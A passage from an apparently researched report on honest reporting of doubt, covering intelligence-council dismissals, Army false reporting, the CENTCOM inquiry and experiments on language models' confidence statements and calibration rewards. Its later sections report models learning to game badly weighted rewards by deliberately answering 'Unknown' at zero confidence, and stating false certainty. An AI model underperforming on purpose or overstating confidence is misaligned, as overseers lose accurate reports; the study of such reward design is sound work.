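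Details leaked to the press in late March. Emails later made public show that Gabbard's chief of staff told the Council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. In early April they finished a new version that softened the language but kept the same conclusion. ODNI released it in early May in response to a public records request. About a week later Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience.

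Gabbard's office gave a different reason. It said that the two officials had opposed Trump and that Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, but it offered no examples (Klepper, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*, Associated Press, 2025). Officials also told the Washington Examiner that whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda (*Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council*, Colorado Politics, 2025).

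Critics think Gabbard punished the two for their conclusion. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, employees could only conclude that their jobs depended on producing analysis that suited the president. Curlee writes that Collins lost his career for refusing to "rethink" the finding.

Until the government publishes its evidence, the emails and the timing make the critics' account more likely than the official one. The emails show that a senior aide wanted the text changed for political reasons, and the dismissals came days after its release. But neither proves Gabbard's motive. New administrations often replace senior officials, and the whistleblower complaints may contain something that would change this assessment. Both longer critical accounts come from former CIA officers who oppose what the administration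 has done to their profession.

If the critics are right, the system protected the Council's judgment but not the people who delivered it. The conclusion survived a demand for revision and reached the public. The ombuds could have looked into the pressure on the Council, but nothing in Directive 203 lets him stop a dismissal. The rules on recorded dissent were also of little use, because Collins and Langan-Riekhof were delivering the Council's official view, not a minority one, and the disagreement came from above.

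If the government is right, a complaint channel did work for the people who reported Collins. People with a grievance against an honest analyst can use such a channel as easily as an analyst under pressure can. An independent review of the evidence would help in both cases. Curlee proposes one in which Congress would get written notice whenever a director removed the Council's chair, and the ombuds would send the oversight committees his own assessment.

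News reports also left out some of the assessment's uncertainty, so many readers saw the disputed judgment without the Council's hedge. Klepper writes that the Council "found no coordination" between the government and the gang, which sounds close to a fact. Other accounts keep the uncertainty, describing coordination as "unlikely" or the government as "most likely not" in control.

The dismissals probably made other analysts more careful about what they wrote, but the evidence is testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) describes shaken morale, and Curlee believes officers have learned to keep quiet. She connects this to the war with Iran in 2026, when the White House seemed surprised that Tehran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz. That surprise could mean that analysts kept quiet or that officials ignored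 a clear warning. A better indicator, which Just Security suggests, is whether analysts stop using footnotes and the ombuds. Someone with access to the classified reports could count the footnotes before and after May 2025.

### The Council since 2025

The Council lost many more people in the following year. By late June 2026, about 20 of its staff had left or been forced out, including senior officers responsible for analysis on Russia, China and Europe. ODNI had also just put Will Ruger, the deputy director for mission integration, on administrative leave. The ombuds who handles analysts' complaints about political pressure reports to the person in that post.

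These departures are harder to interpret than the dismissals of 2025 because ODNI as a whole was shrinking. It had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half as many by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had wanted a smaller office for years. He denied that there were mass firings and called the cuts a step in the right direction. Several former officials criticized how the administration made the cuts but agreed that ODNI was too big.

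Gabbard left in June 2026. Her permanent successor, Jay Clayton, took office in August and wants to return ODNI to its "traditional" work of coordinating the agencies, according to New York Times reporting cited in Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). In November he began asking some former staff to come back. He started with people on loan from other agencies whom ODNI had sent home, according to NBC News, quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

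The Council depends on such loans, but the CIA was reluctant to make them. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported on November 23 that poor relations between the CIA and ODNI were still disrupting the strategic analysis they produce for the White House and Congress.

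## Surveys and inquiries on what officers leave out of reports

A dissent channel is for officers who have decided to object, but many officers leave the awkward fact out of the report instead. They may know the official words for doubt and still not use them.

A report can mislead in four ways. The lieutenant at the bridge is lying if she writes that two scouts saw the vehicles when only one did. She is leaving something out if she doesn't mention that only one scout saw them. She is softening the wording if she writes "reduced visibility" when the scout could barely see the road. She has made an honest error if the scout mistook two trucks for armored vehicles and she believed him.

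A lie, an omission, an unnoticed error and an editor's softened wording may all give a battalion the same false picture, but researchers need different evidence to identify each. In interviews, officers can admit to lies and omissions they remember, but not to errors they never noticed. Investigators can compare drafts to find words that an editor softened, and they can check claims against other records. They usually need an email or a confession to show that somebody meant to deceive.

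### 297 days of training in a 256-day year

Wong and Gerras, two retired Army officers who became professors at the Army War College, collected many such admissions in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They talked with scores of officers and some civilians. The groups were captains at two Army posts (including some Marines), majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. They list no lieutenants, though some of the captains described their time as platoon leaders.

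The study began with evidence that the Army required more training than units had time to complete. In 2002, a War College study had found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training a year from company commanders, who had 256 days available, so even a perfect commander would have had to skip about a seventh of it. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and paperwork in the cycle before a deployment. But units could rarely report that they hadn't finished.

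Most officers at first denied ever sending a false report. After about 20 minutes, they started to use phrases like "hand waving" and "checking the box", and then gave examples. One squad had its smartest soldier take an online course nine times, once for each member. A captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if they had to move. Another unit gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls," and counted this as the quarterly training on preventing sexual assault.

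Reporting deadlines caused some false reports. A brigade commander's report was due on Friday, so his battalions reported on Thursday and their companies on Wednesday. The companies had to forecast events that had not happened yet and report them as facts.

Officers also distorted reports on deployment. According to one colonel, a new American unit would rate the local forces it worked with lower than the previous unit had, then raise the ratings as its own departure approached. Anyone with the old ratings could check this claim by looking for a drop at each handover.

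The reports most like the lieutenant's were more reliable, though not completely. One officer said that people sent prompt and accurate reports about enemy sightings, firefights and casualties because everyone knew what those reports were for. But each contact with the enemy also required a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account of the incident. A senior officer said some people avoided making storyboards by not reporting contacts at all. A captain said he reported incidents by voice and debriefed properly, but pasted old text into the slides. If his case is typical, commanders heard a fair account over the radio, but the written record would mislead anyone who studied it later.

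### How officers justified it

The officers' most common excuse was that the requirement was "dumb". Others said they had acted for the mission or for their soldiers. One captain described a bomb that injured a platoon leader and the man replacing him. The captain falsified how far one of them had stood from the explosion so that nobody would order an evacuation for a possible brain injury. He believed his soldiers would die without a leader. He may have been right about the danger, but because he falsified the distance, his superiors could not weigh that danger against the risk to the injured man.

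Wong and Gerras use the psychologists' term "ethical fading" to describe how people stop seeing a choice, such as whether to report truthfully, as a moral one. Euphemisms, repetition and distance from the person being deceived all contribute. An officer who would hate to lie to his commander's face may feel little when he falsely ticks a box on a form.

These excuses may do more harm because officers disagree about which reports are trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had accidentally fired a weapon, while others, especially in the combat arms, considered this a serious breach of discipline. A commander therefore can't know which reports their senders thought worth getting right.

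The study didn't use a random sample or count false reports, so it can't support Wong and Gerras's claim that most officers routinely lie. They also pressed people for specifics and chose which answers to print. Officers who admit to telling superiors what they want to hear might also have told Wong and Gerras what the two professors wanted to hear.

On the other hand, people seldom invent stories that make them look dishonest, and those who received the reports gave the same account as those who sent them. As early as 1970, another War College study called inaccurate reporting "rampant" and found that officers of every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, perceived it.

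The director of the Army institute that published *Lying to Ourselves* endorsed its argument in a foreword. The Center for International Maritime Security later reprinted an excerpt as *Lying to Ourselves, Part Two*, with a note that the problem extends beyond one service.

### How a penalty corrupts a report

These examples suggest that officers have a reason to misreport when a report is also used to evaluate them. Suppose 85 of a company's 100 soldiers have finished an hour-long course. Brigade wants the figure to plan training, but also uses it to compare commanders. If every other company claims 100 percent, the commander who truthfully reports 85 looks like a bad leader. One officer described this very case.

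Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the commander loses 1 point of reputation for reporting 85 percent. He would lose 20 points if he were caught falsely reporting 100 percent, but brigade checks only one report in a hundred, so he loses just 0.2 points on average by lying and does better than if he told the truth. Honesty would become the better choice if brigade checked more than one report in twenty, or if it reduced the penalty for reporting 85 percent to less than 0.2 points.

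Readers then start to discount the reports. Army staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and some had submitted false figures themselves in earlier jobs. If brigade staff assume that "100" usually means about 85, they may read an honest 85 as 70, which discourages honesty further. A commander who really did train everyone gets no credit. And because nobody bases decisions on figures they don't believe, the next false entry seems harmless.

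The form can make things worse. A box marked "complete" has no room for "85 done, the rest back from leave on Monday", so even a commander willing to admit the shortfall has to choose between two misleading answers.

The same pressures can keep doubt out of reports. If a commander treats "low confidence" as a sign of a weak officer, the lieutenant has a reason to leave it out. She is also less likely to be caught than the captain with the broken vehicles, because an inspector can test a truck but has no direct way to check how sure she was at dusk. The only real check is to score many of her forecasts against what happened, as the Canadian intelligence unit did with its analysts' work.

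Wong and Gerras recommend that leaders admit the problem, that a central authority review the total load of requirements, and that commanders aim for 100 percent compliance but accept an honest report of 85 percent. For minor matters, they would have the Army audit a sample of units instead of asking every officer to certify compliance. These measures would address different parts of the problem, but Wong and Gerras did not test them. The order probably matters, because auditing units while the requirements were still impossible to meet would mostly punish whichever officers the Army happened to check.

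A service could also exclude admitted shortfalls from an officer's evaluation, much as some AI developers reward a model's honesty separately from its work on the task.

### The Central Command inquiry

U.S. Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. In May 2015, two people who worked on its intelligence reports complained that their leaders were skewing reports on the war against the Islamic State. The leaders had allegedly imposed a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and the Islamic State was struggling. Both complainants accused Major General Steven Grove, the director of intelligence, and his civilian deputy, Gregory Ryckman. One also accused a senior civilian, William Rizzio. All three men denied the allegations.

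The main account of the case is the Defense Department Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017). The inspectors interviewed 120 witnesses and searched more than 17 million files. They counted a report as falsified if someone wrote or edited it knowing it was inaccurate. A few witnesses believed this had happened, but none gave an example, and the inspectors did not substantiate the charge. They also found no intentional or systematic distortion.

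Many analysts disagreed. Of the 82 the inspectors asked, 33 thought their leaders imposed a narrative, 21 thought bad news had to meet a higher burden of proof, and 22 thought it needed more sources. Forty of the 82 believed at least one of these. This share is probably too low, because the inspectors did not specifically ask 34 of them about proof or sources. Among the 48 they did ask, 27 (56 percent) believed at least one. But the inspectors had sought out people the complainants named, which could have raised the share. In a separate 2015 ODNI survey, 45 of 119 analysts and managers at the command (38 percent) believed that someone had tried to distort or suppress analysis in the face of persuasive evidence.

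The analysts' most concrete complaint was that editors softened their words, changing "retreat" to "relocated" when Iraqi troops pulled back, and "slow" to "deliberate". The inspectors found no list of banned words, and some supposedly banned words had appeared in finished reports. They did find a case where "flee" had become "leave". Other witnesses said the leaders wanted standard military terms and less emotional language. "Leave" is hardly a more military word than "flee", but an editor with no evidence of panic might reasonably prefer it.

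To look for a pattern, the inspectors drew a random sample of 140 reports from 1,301 and found both the first draft and the final version of 137. Editors had made 60 edits that changed the tone in 32 of these reports.

| Effect of the edit | Islamic State | Iraqi forces |
|---|---|---|
| Made them look stronger | 15 | 7 |
| Made them look weaker | 30 | 8 |

Thirty edits made the Islamic State look weaker, and 15 made it look stronger. If each edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. But edits to the same report are not independent, and the difference was not significant in the inspectors' own test. When the inspectors judged the tone of whole reports, they found the opposite pattern, as nine reports became more favorable to the Islamic State and five became less favorable. The sample is therefore weak evidence of a slant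 in the editing.

It is even weaker evidence that the reports were sound, because the inspectors compared final versions with first drafts and so could not detect anything an analyst had decided not to write. They concluded that some analysts had censored themselves by not submitting assessments they thought would conflict with the leaders' narrative. An analyst who expects an editor to strike out "fled" may write "withdrew" from the start, and the comparison then shows no edit. One division leader said that after enough tongue-lashings from a three-star general, people start looking for a less inflammatory way to state the same facts.

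The inspectors found that the command sometimes left unconfirmed intelligence out of its reports when it could have included it with a caveat. It did so because Grove preferred judgments that analysts could make with high confidence and greatly valued what commanders on the ground told him. On one slide about an Iraqi unit, Ryckman wrote that analysts should "NEVER" comment on such actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters. He later changed this to "VERY SELDOM".

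A rule like that would stop the lieutenant's message about one scout in bad light from reaching the commander, even though nobody had lied and every sentence the commander did receive could be true. The rule also gave a say to people with a stake in the answer. American troops in Iraq were training the Iraqi forces, so a report that those forces had run away reflected badly on their trainers.

Analysts may also have feared a penalty that their leaders did not intend. A staff officer's slide went outside the command before Grove or his superior, General Lloyd Austin, had seen it. Austin criticized Grove because the slide contradicted what Grove had told a congressional delegation, and Grove rebuked the staff officer in front of a large audience. The inspectors did not call the rebuke unfair, but some analysts concluded that the officer had got into trouble for making the Islamic State look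 successful.

Word of the analysts' suspicions also did not pass easily up the chain of command. The commander of the intelligence center said he had told Grove about them eight or ten times, while Grove remembered being told once.

The finding of "no intentional distortion" means only that the inspectors searched hard for evidence of bad intent and didn't find it. Of the 32 reports whose tone changed, they could tell who made the change, or at what level, in only nine, and they could establish the reason in only one.

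A Joint Task Force of the House of Representatives had been harsher in 2016. It found that management changes at the command had led to reports inconsistent with the judgments of many senior analysts. It also found the reports more optimistic than those of other agencies and typically more optimistic than events warranted, according to a passage quoted by HSToday. Both inquiries could be right, since reports can be too optimistic without anyone intending it. However, the task force relied on case studies, which may not have been typical. To measure the optimism properly, someone would have to compare all the command's forecasts with what happened.

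The inspectors made 29 recommendations, including better feedback to analysts and clearer guidance on how editors review analysts' work, according to Courthouse News. They also suggested anonymous ways to raise concerns, such as a suggestion box or an ombudsman. General Joseph Votel, who had replaced Austin, said the command was acting on the recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017).

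### Asking analysts whether their organizations follow the rules

*Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) reports a survey of 108 intelligence professionals that was linked to a NATO research group and extended beyond a single command. Respondents said how strongly they supported the standards in Directive 203 and, separately, how well they believed their organizations complied. They strongly supported all of the standards.

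That makes it less likely that analysts omit their doubts because they reject the rules, but people who support a rule don't always follow it. In an Army survey that Wong and Gerras cite, 93 percent of more than 20,000 respondents thought the Army's values, which include honor and integrity, matched their own well. Many of the officers who admitted to false reports would probably have agreed.

Answers about compliance are also hard to interpret because analysts see their own drafts and the edits to them but little of their colleagues' work. At Central Command, 40 analysts thought their leaders treated intelligence unfairly in some way, while 42 who worked for the same leaders expressed no such belief. A low compliance rating may therefore reflect distrust of a boss as much as broken rules, and a high one may come from people who have stopped noticing the omissions.

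Some analysts may not know the rules. The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, new analysts at four military intelligence organizations, including the Office of Naval Intelligence and U.S. Cyber Command, received no training in the directive's standards. An analyst who has never heard of confidence levels may omit them out of ignorance rather than fear, and removing the penalties for candor would not help.

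## Experiments on confidence statements by language models

Officers leave doubts out of reports partly because the same reports affect their careers. Developers score a language model's answers during training, and a badly chosen score can reward false certainty, just as an impatient commander can. Unlike the commander, developers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and compare its verbalized confidence (the number or phrase it writes to express how sure it is) with how often its answers are correct.

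### What models mean by "likely"

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 expressions of uncertainty into short passages and asked models what percentage each one stood for. They compared the answers with those of 123 people in an earlier survey. The study has since appeared in the journal npj Complexity, according to a co-author writing in Fortune (2026). The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and ERNIE 4) are old, all dating from 2023 or earlier.

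GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 probability expressions. Its median answer matched theirs for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 15 percentage points away for "likely" and 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". A misreading of 15 points adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score. In the experiment with NATO's table, readers who saw a probability word alone added roughly twice that, so people seem to misread each other at least as badly as they would misread GPT-4.

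Changing the prompt language from English to Chinese had a larger effect, shifting the median for "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. This supports the NATO analysts' old argument for using numbers in a coalition.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the newest. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. They compared the answers with human figures from the review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues also used. On average, the models ranked the expressions as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. People's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%.

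The models rated both positive words and negative words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", too high. Petridis and colleagues stress the bias on negative words in their abstract, but it was only about 2 points larger on average than the bias on positive words. They call this difference suggestive, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at 37. Part of this gap comes from averaging. People's answers tend to cluster near zero and near 50, so few people mean 37. In the CIA's old survey, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50, almost the same as the models' figure. Kent left "possible" off his scale, and models should avoid it too.

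The researchers also tested whether models use words consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would have given an average difference of 25, and four smaller models did worse than that. One copy of a leading model should therefore be able to read another copy's report with fairly little loss of meaning.

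Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but confused a few. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, sometimes gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

### The words models use about their own answers

A model may translate "likely" as 70 percent but be right only half the time when it calls its own answers "likely." Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested how models use such words about their own answers. They built a table of 115 expressions from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 hedge their answers to questions, converted the hedges to numbers with the table, and checked whether right answers got higher numbers than wrong ones.

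The models' hedges distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, though often only modestly. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges did slightly worse than chance.

Duan and colleagues then fitted a new table to each model's record, so that a word's value depended on how often the model had been right when using it. For rare phrases, they also drew on data from similar common ones. They report that the fitted table was better at spotting wrong answers than other methods that need only one answer, and about as good as methods that make the model answer many times. Mandel and Barnes similarly used the Canadian analysts' record to correct their forecasts. The correction has the same weakness here, because the record may no longer apply once the developer updates the model.

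Models also seem to express uncertainty better in words than in numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 80 models and found that hedging words were better calibrated than stated figures and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A smaller study, *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), gave one model questions on which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty on 14 percent of them when it answered in words. When it had to choose a number, it did so on 80 percent, usually by picking the top of the scale.

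The students at the National War College were also more overconfident when they expressed their confidence in numbers than in words, but the causes may be quite different. The numbers a model gives depend on its training, which developers can change.

### How people read a model's confidence

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent experiment on readers in *When Should I Trust This?* Several of them worked at Meta at the time. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. Some screenshots also indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85 or 30), or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

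People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. That gap is small for confidence levels as far apart as 85 and 30 percent, and showing confidence as a label or a percentage made no clear difference to it. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw a label, but the effect of format disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right.

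The experiment can't show whether confidence statements help people catch errors. It paired high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so relying on the stated confidence could not help anyone tell them apart. It also measured opinions of a single screenshot, while someone who oversees a model for months can learn how far to trust its figures.

Warren and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight young people can't show how common each reading is, but it would be dangerous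 for an overseer to assume that a confident answer had already been checked.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether hedges help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes one in which hedging made people accept fewer of an AI system's answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. Judging a source by its past accuracy is sensible, but it requires the reader to find out which earlier answers were right.

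*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which the placement of uncertainty in an AI's answer also affected how people used it. A statement about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decisions. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They apparently relied on these marks instead of checking the answer, so a detailed caveat can reduce scrutiny.

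### A word table or a number for overseers

The evidence on human readers favors including a number in confidence statements, but the evidence on models leans toward words, since models tend to be more overconfident when they use numbers. A fixed table such as Directive 203's doesn't resolve this. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, but a model that writes "likely" may be right far more or less often than that.

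A model could write a confidence word, and a program could print beside it how often the model had been right when it used that word on similar tasks. The overseer would read "likely (right 64 percent of the time on tasks like this)". This would be more useful than an official range for the word because it comes from the model's own record, but someone would have to keep that record and redo it after each update to the model.

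If the developer can train the model to give accurate numbers, a plain number is simpler, and a program can act on it directly, for instance by sending every answer below 80 percent to a person. In either format, the report should name the claim the figure refers to. "There is an 80 percent chance that this change fixes the bug" is less likely to cause the interviewees' misunderstandings than "confidence: 80%".

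### A reward for honest confidence

Training that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else does not penalize guessing or overstating confidence. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.60 points on average whether it states 60 percent confidence, states 90 percent, or gives no confidence level.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence counts. They call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

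reward = 1 if right (0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for that one answer.

Suppose again that the model has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it states 90 percent, a right answer scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81, so the average is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it states 60 percent, a right answer scores 0.84 and a wrong one scores −0.36, so the average is 0.36. Overstating its confidence therefore lowers the model's average score by 0.09.

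For any chance p of being right, the average works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by setting q = p, which makes the second term zero and leaves p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. So the two goals don't conflict, at least in theory.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects such rewards to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. In the quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold the model knows in advance. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75 percent.

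The RLCR reward equals the weighted average result over many such quizzes with different thresholds t, where the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. The weights are proportional to 1 − t, so lower thresholds count for more. One honest number therefore serves both an overseer who wants to act at 70 percent confidence and another who wants to act only at 95.

### Why the penalty must be bounded

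The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. It gives a wrong answer a penalty of −ln(1 − q), which is 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and grows without limit as q approaches 1, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

A harsher penalty for false certainty can give a model a reason to fail on purpose. Suppose the model writes "Unknown", which the grader marks wrong, and states zero confidence. Its reward is 0, with no penalty, because it predicted its failure perfectly. Under RLCR, which uses the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 60 percent chance of success gets an average reward of 0.36, so trying is better. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the average reward for the same attempt is −0.07, and giving up is better whenever the chance of success is below about 65 percent.

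A bounded score can also cause this problem if it is weighted too heavily. If the Brier penalty counts double, giving up earns the most reward when the chance of being right is below 50 percent. Tan and colleagues proved a general condition for avoiding the problem. It amounts to checking that a reward that favors honest confidence never gives less for a right answer than for a wrong answer with the same stated confidence.

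The researchers also showed that models learn to give up. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To answer, the model had to combine facts from several passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
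| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness, Brier penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, where the incentive to give up was strongest. In some failed runs, the model ended up answering "Unknown" at zero confidence. An officer whose commander punished every error severely and gave little credit for being right might also stop making forecasts.

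A faulty reward doesn't always do this damage. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy, but on another it reduced accuracy to zero. A developer who tested only the first set would have missed the problem.

*Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, rewards stated confidence with a logarithmic score and gives no separate point for a right answer. It clips the score to limit the penalty for any single mistake. But clipping can't make an honest attempt at a hard question score better than a deliberately wrong answer given with near-zero confidence, as long as that wrong answer receives almost no penalty. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to such methods. It matters less if the answers are already fixed and the model only has to learn how confident to be in them.

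Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Under all of them, the model does best by stating the true probability, so the imbalance matters only when the stated probability is wrong. In most of their tests, the models leaned in the intended direction. A developer could use a reward that punishes overconfidence more when a false "done" would do much more harm than an unnecessary check. However, the reward with the heaviest penalty for overconfidence reduced accuracy on the easier questions in one mathematics set from 53 to 33 percent, even though it passes the theoretical test.

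### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 questions that require information from several passages. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence. The ranking score is the probability that a random right answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

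| | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar questions** | | |
| Right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration gap | 37 points | 3 points |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Ranking score | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Unfamiliar questions** | | |
| Right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration gap | 46 points | 21 points |
| Brier score | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Ranking score | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness behaved almost exactly as if it claimed 100 percent confidence every time. Since 63 percent of its answers were right, constant 100 percent confidence would give a calibration gap of 37 points, a Brier score of 0.37 and a ranking score of 0.50, which are the figures in the table. Its confidence statements were therefore no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

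Much of the improvement on familiar questions could have come from lower confidence alone. If the correctness-only model had stated 63 percent every time, its Brier score would have been 0.23. But the ranking score rose too, so the RLCR model also learned to distinguish which of its answers were more likely to be correct. Friedman's two-minute briefing and the Canadian analysts' course, by contrast, mostly made people more cautious.

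The skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the typical gap was still 21 points, seven times as large as on familiar ones. When Damani and colleagues had the model answer the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100 percent. Friedman's officials made a similar error when they judged opposite versions of the same statement.

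Training on mathematics showed the same pattern less strongly. The gap fell from 26 points to 10 on mathematics and from 49 to 25 on other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects also fell, from 52.5 to 50.9 percent.

The RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed this step, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on familiar questions rose from 3 points to 9. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its gap fell only from 37 points to 34. Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty evidently does little if training hasn't rewarded it for accurate confidence.

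They also tried training a second model to judge the first model's answers. This worked well on familiar material. On mathematics, the second model's ranking score was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. But it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions, and training and running two models takes more compute.

### Separate figures for the reasoning and the answer

Directive 203 separates how likely a judgment is from how good its basis is. The closest experiment with models is *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), in which a model states one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. *RL-ARC* adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. The model loses points for any gap between the two figures when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong.

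With Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), the calibration gap on unfamiliar questions was 17 points, compared with 22 for RLCR. The ranking score was 0.69, compared with 0.66, and accuracy was slightly higher. On familiar mathematics, the gap hardly changed, but the ranking score rose from 0.76 to 0.83. An older Qwen model improved less.

These gains are useful, but the two figures aren't equivalent to a likelihood and a confidence level. Lee and Lee evaluated how reliable the trained models' reasoning was, but the training reward depends only on the two figures and whether the answer was right, so a model can learn to derive one figure from the other. Most of Samet's captains similarly expected a source rating of A to come with a 1.

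The added penalties also mean that a model no longer maximizes its reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 0.5 (an illustrative value), a model with a 60 percent chance of being right would maximize its reward by stating about 54 percent confidence in the answer and 32 percent in the reasoning. Some of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may therefore come from a general push toward caution, which helps a model that is usually overconfident but would hurt one that isn't.

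A better test would check the second figure against its own outcome. The model could state how likely its answer is to change after one more search or test, then run that search or test and see whether the answer changes. The commander at the bridge wanted to know the same thing about the drone.

### How well calibrated are leading models?

The models in these training experiments are tiny by current standards. Larger commercial models are often better calibrated, but the results depend heavily on the questions.

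*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning, and others had answers that nobody could work out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 percent confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

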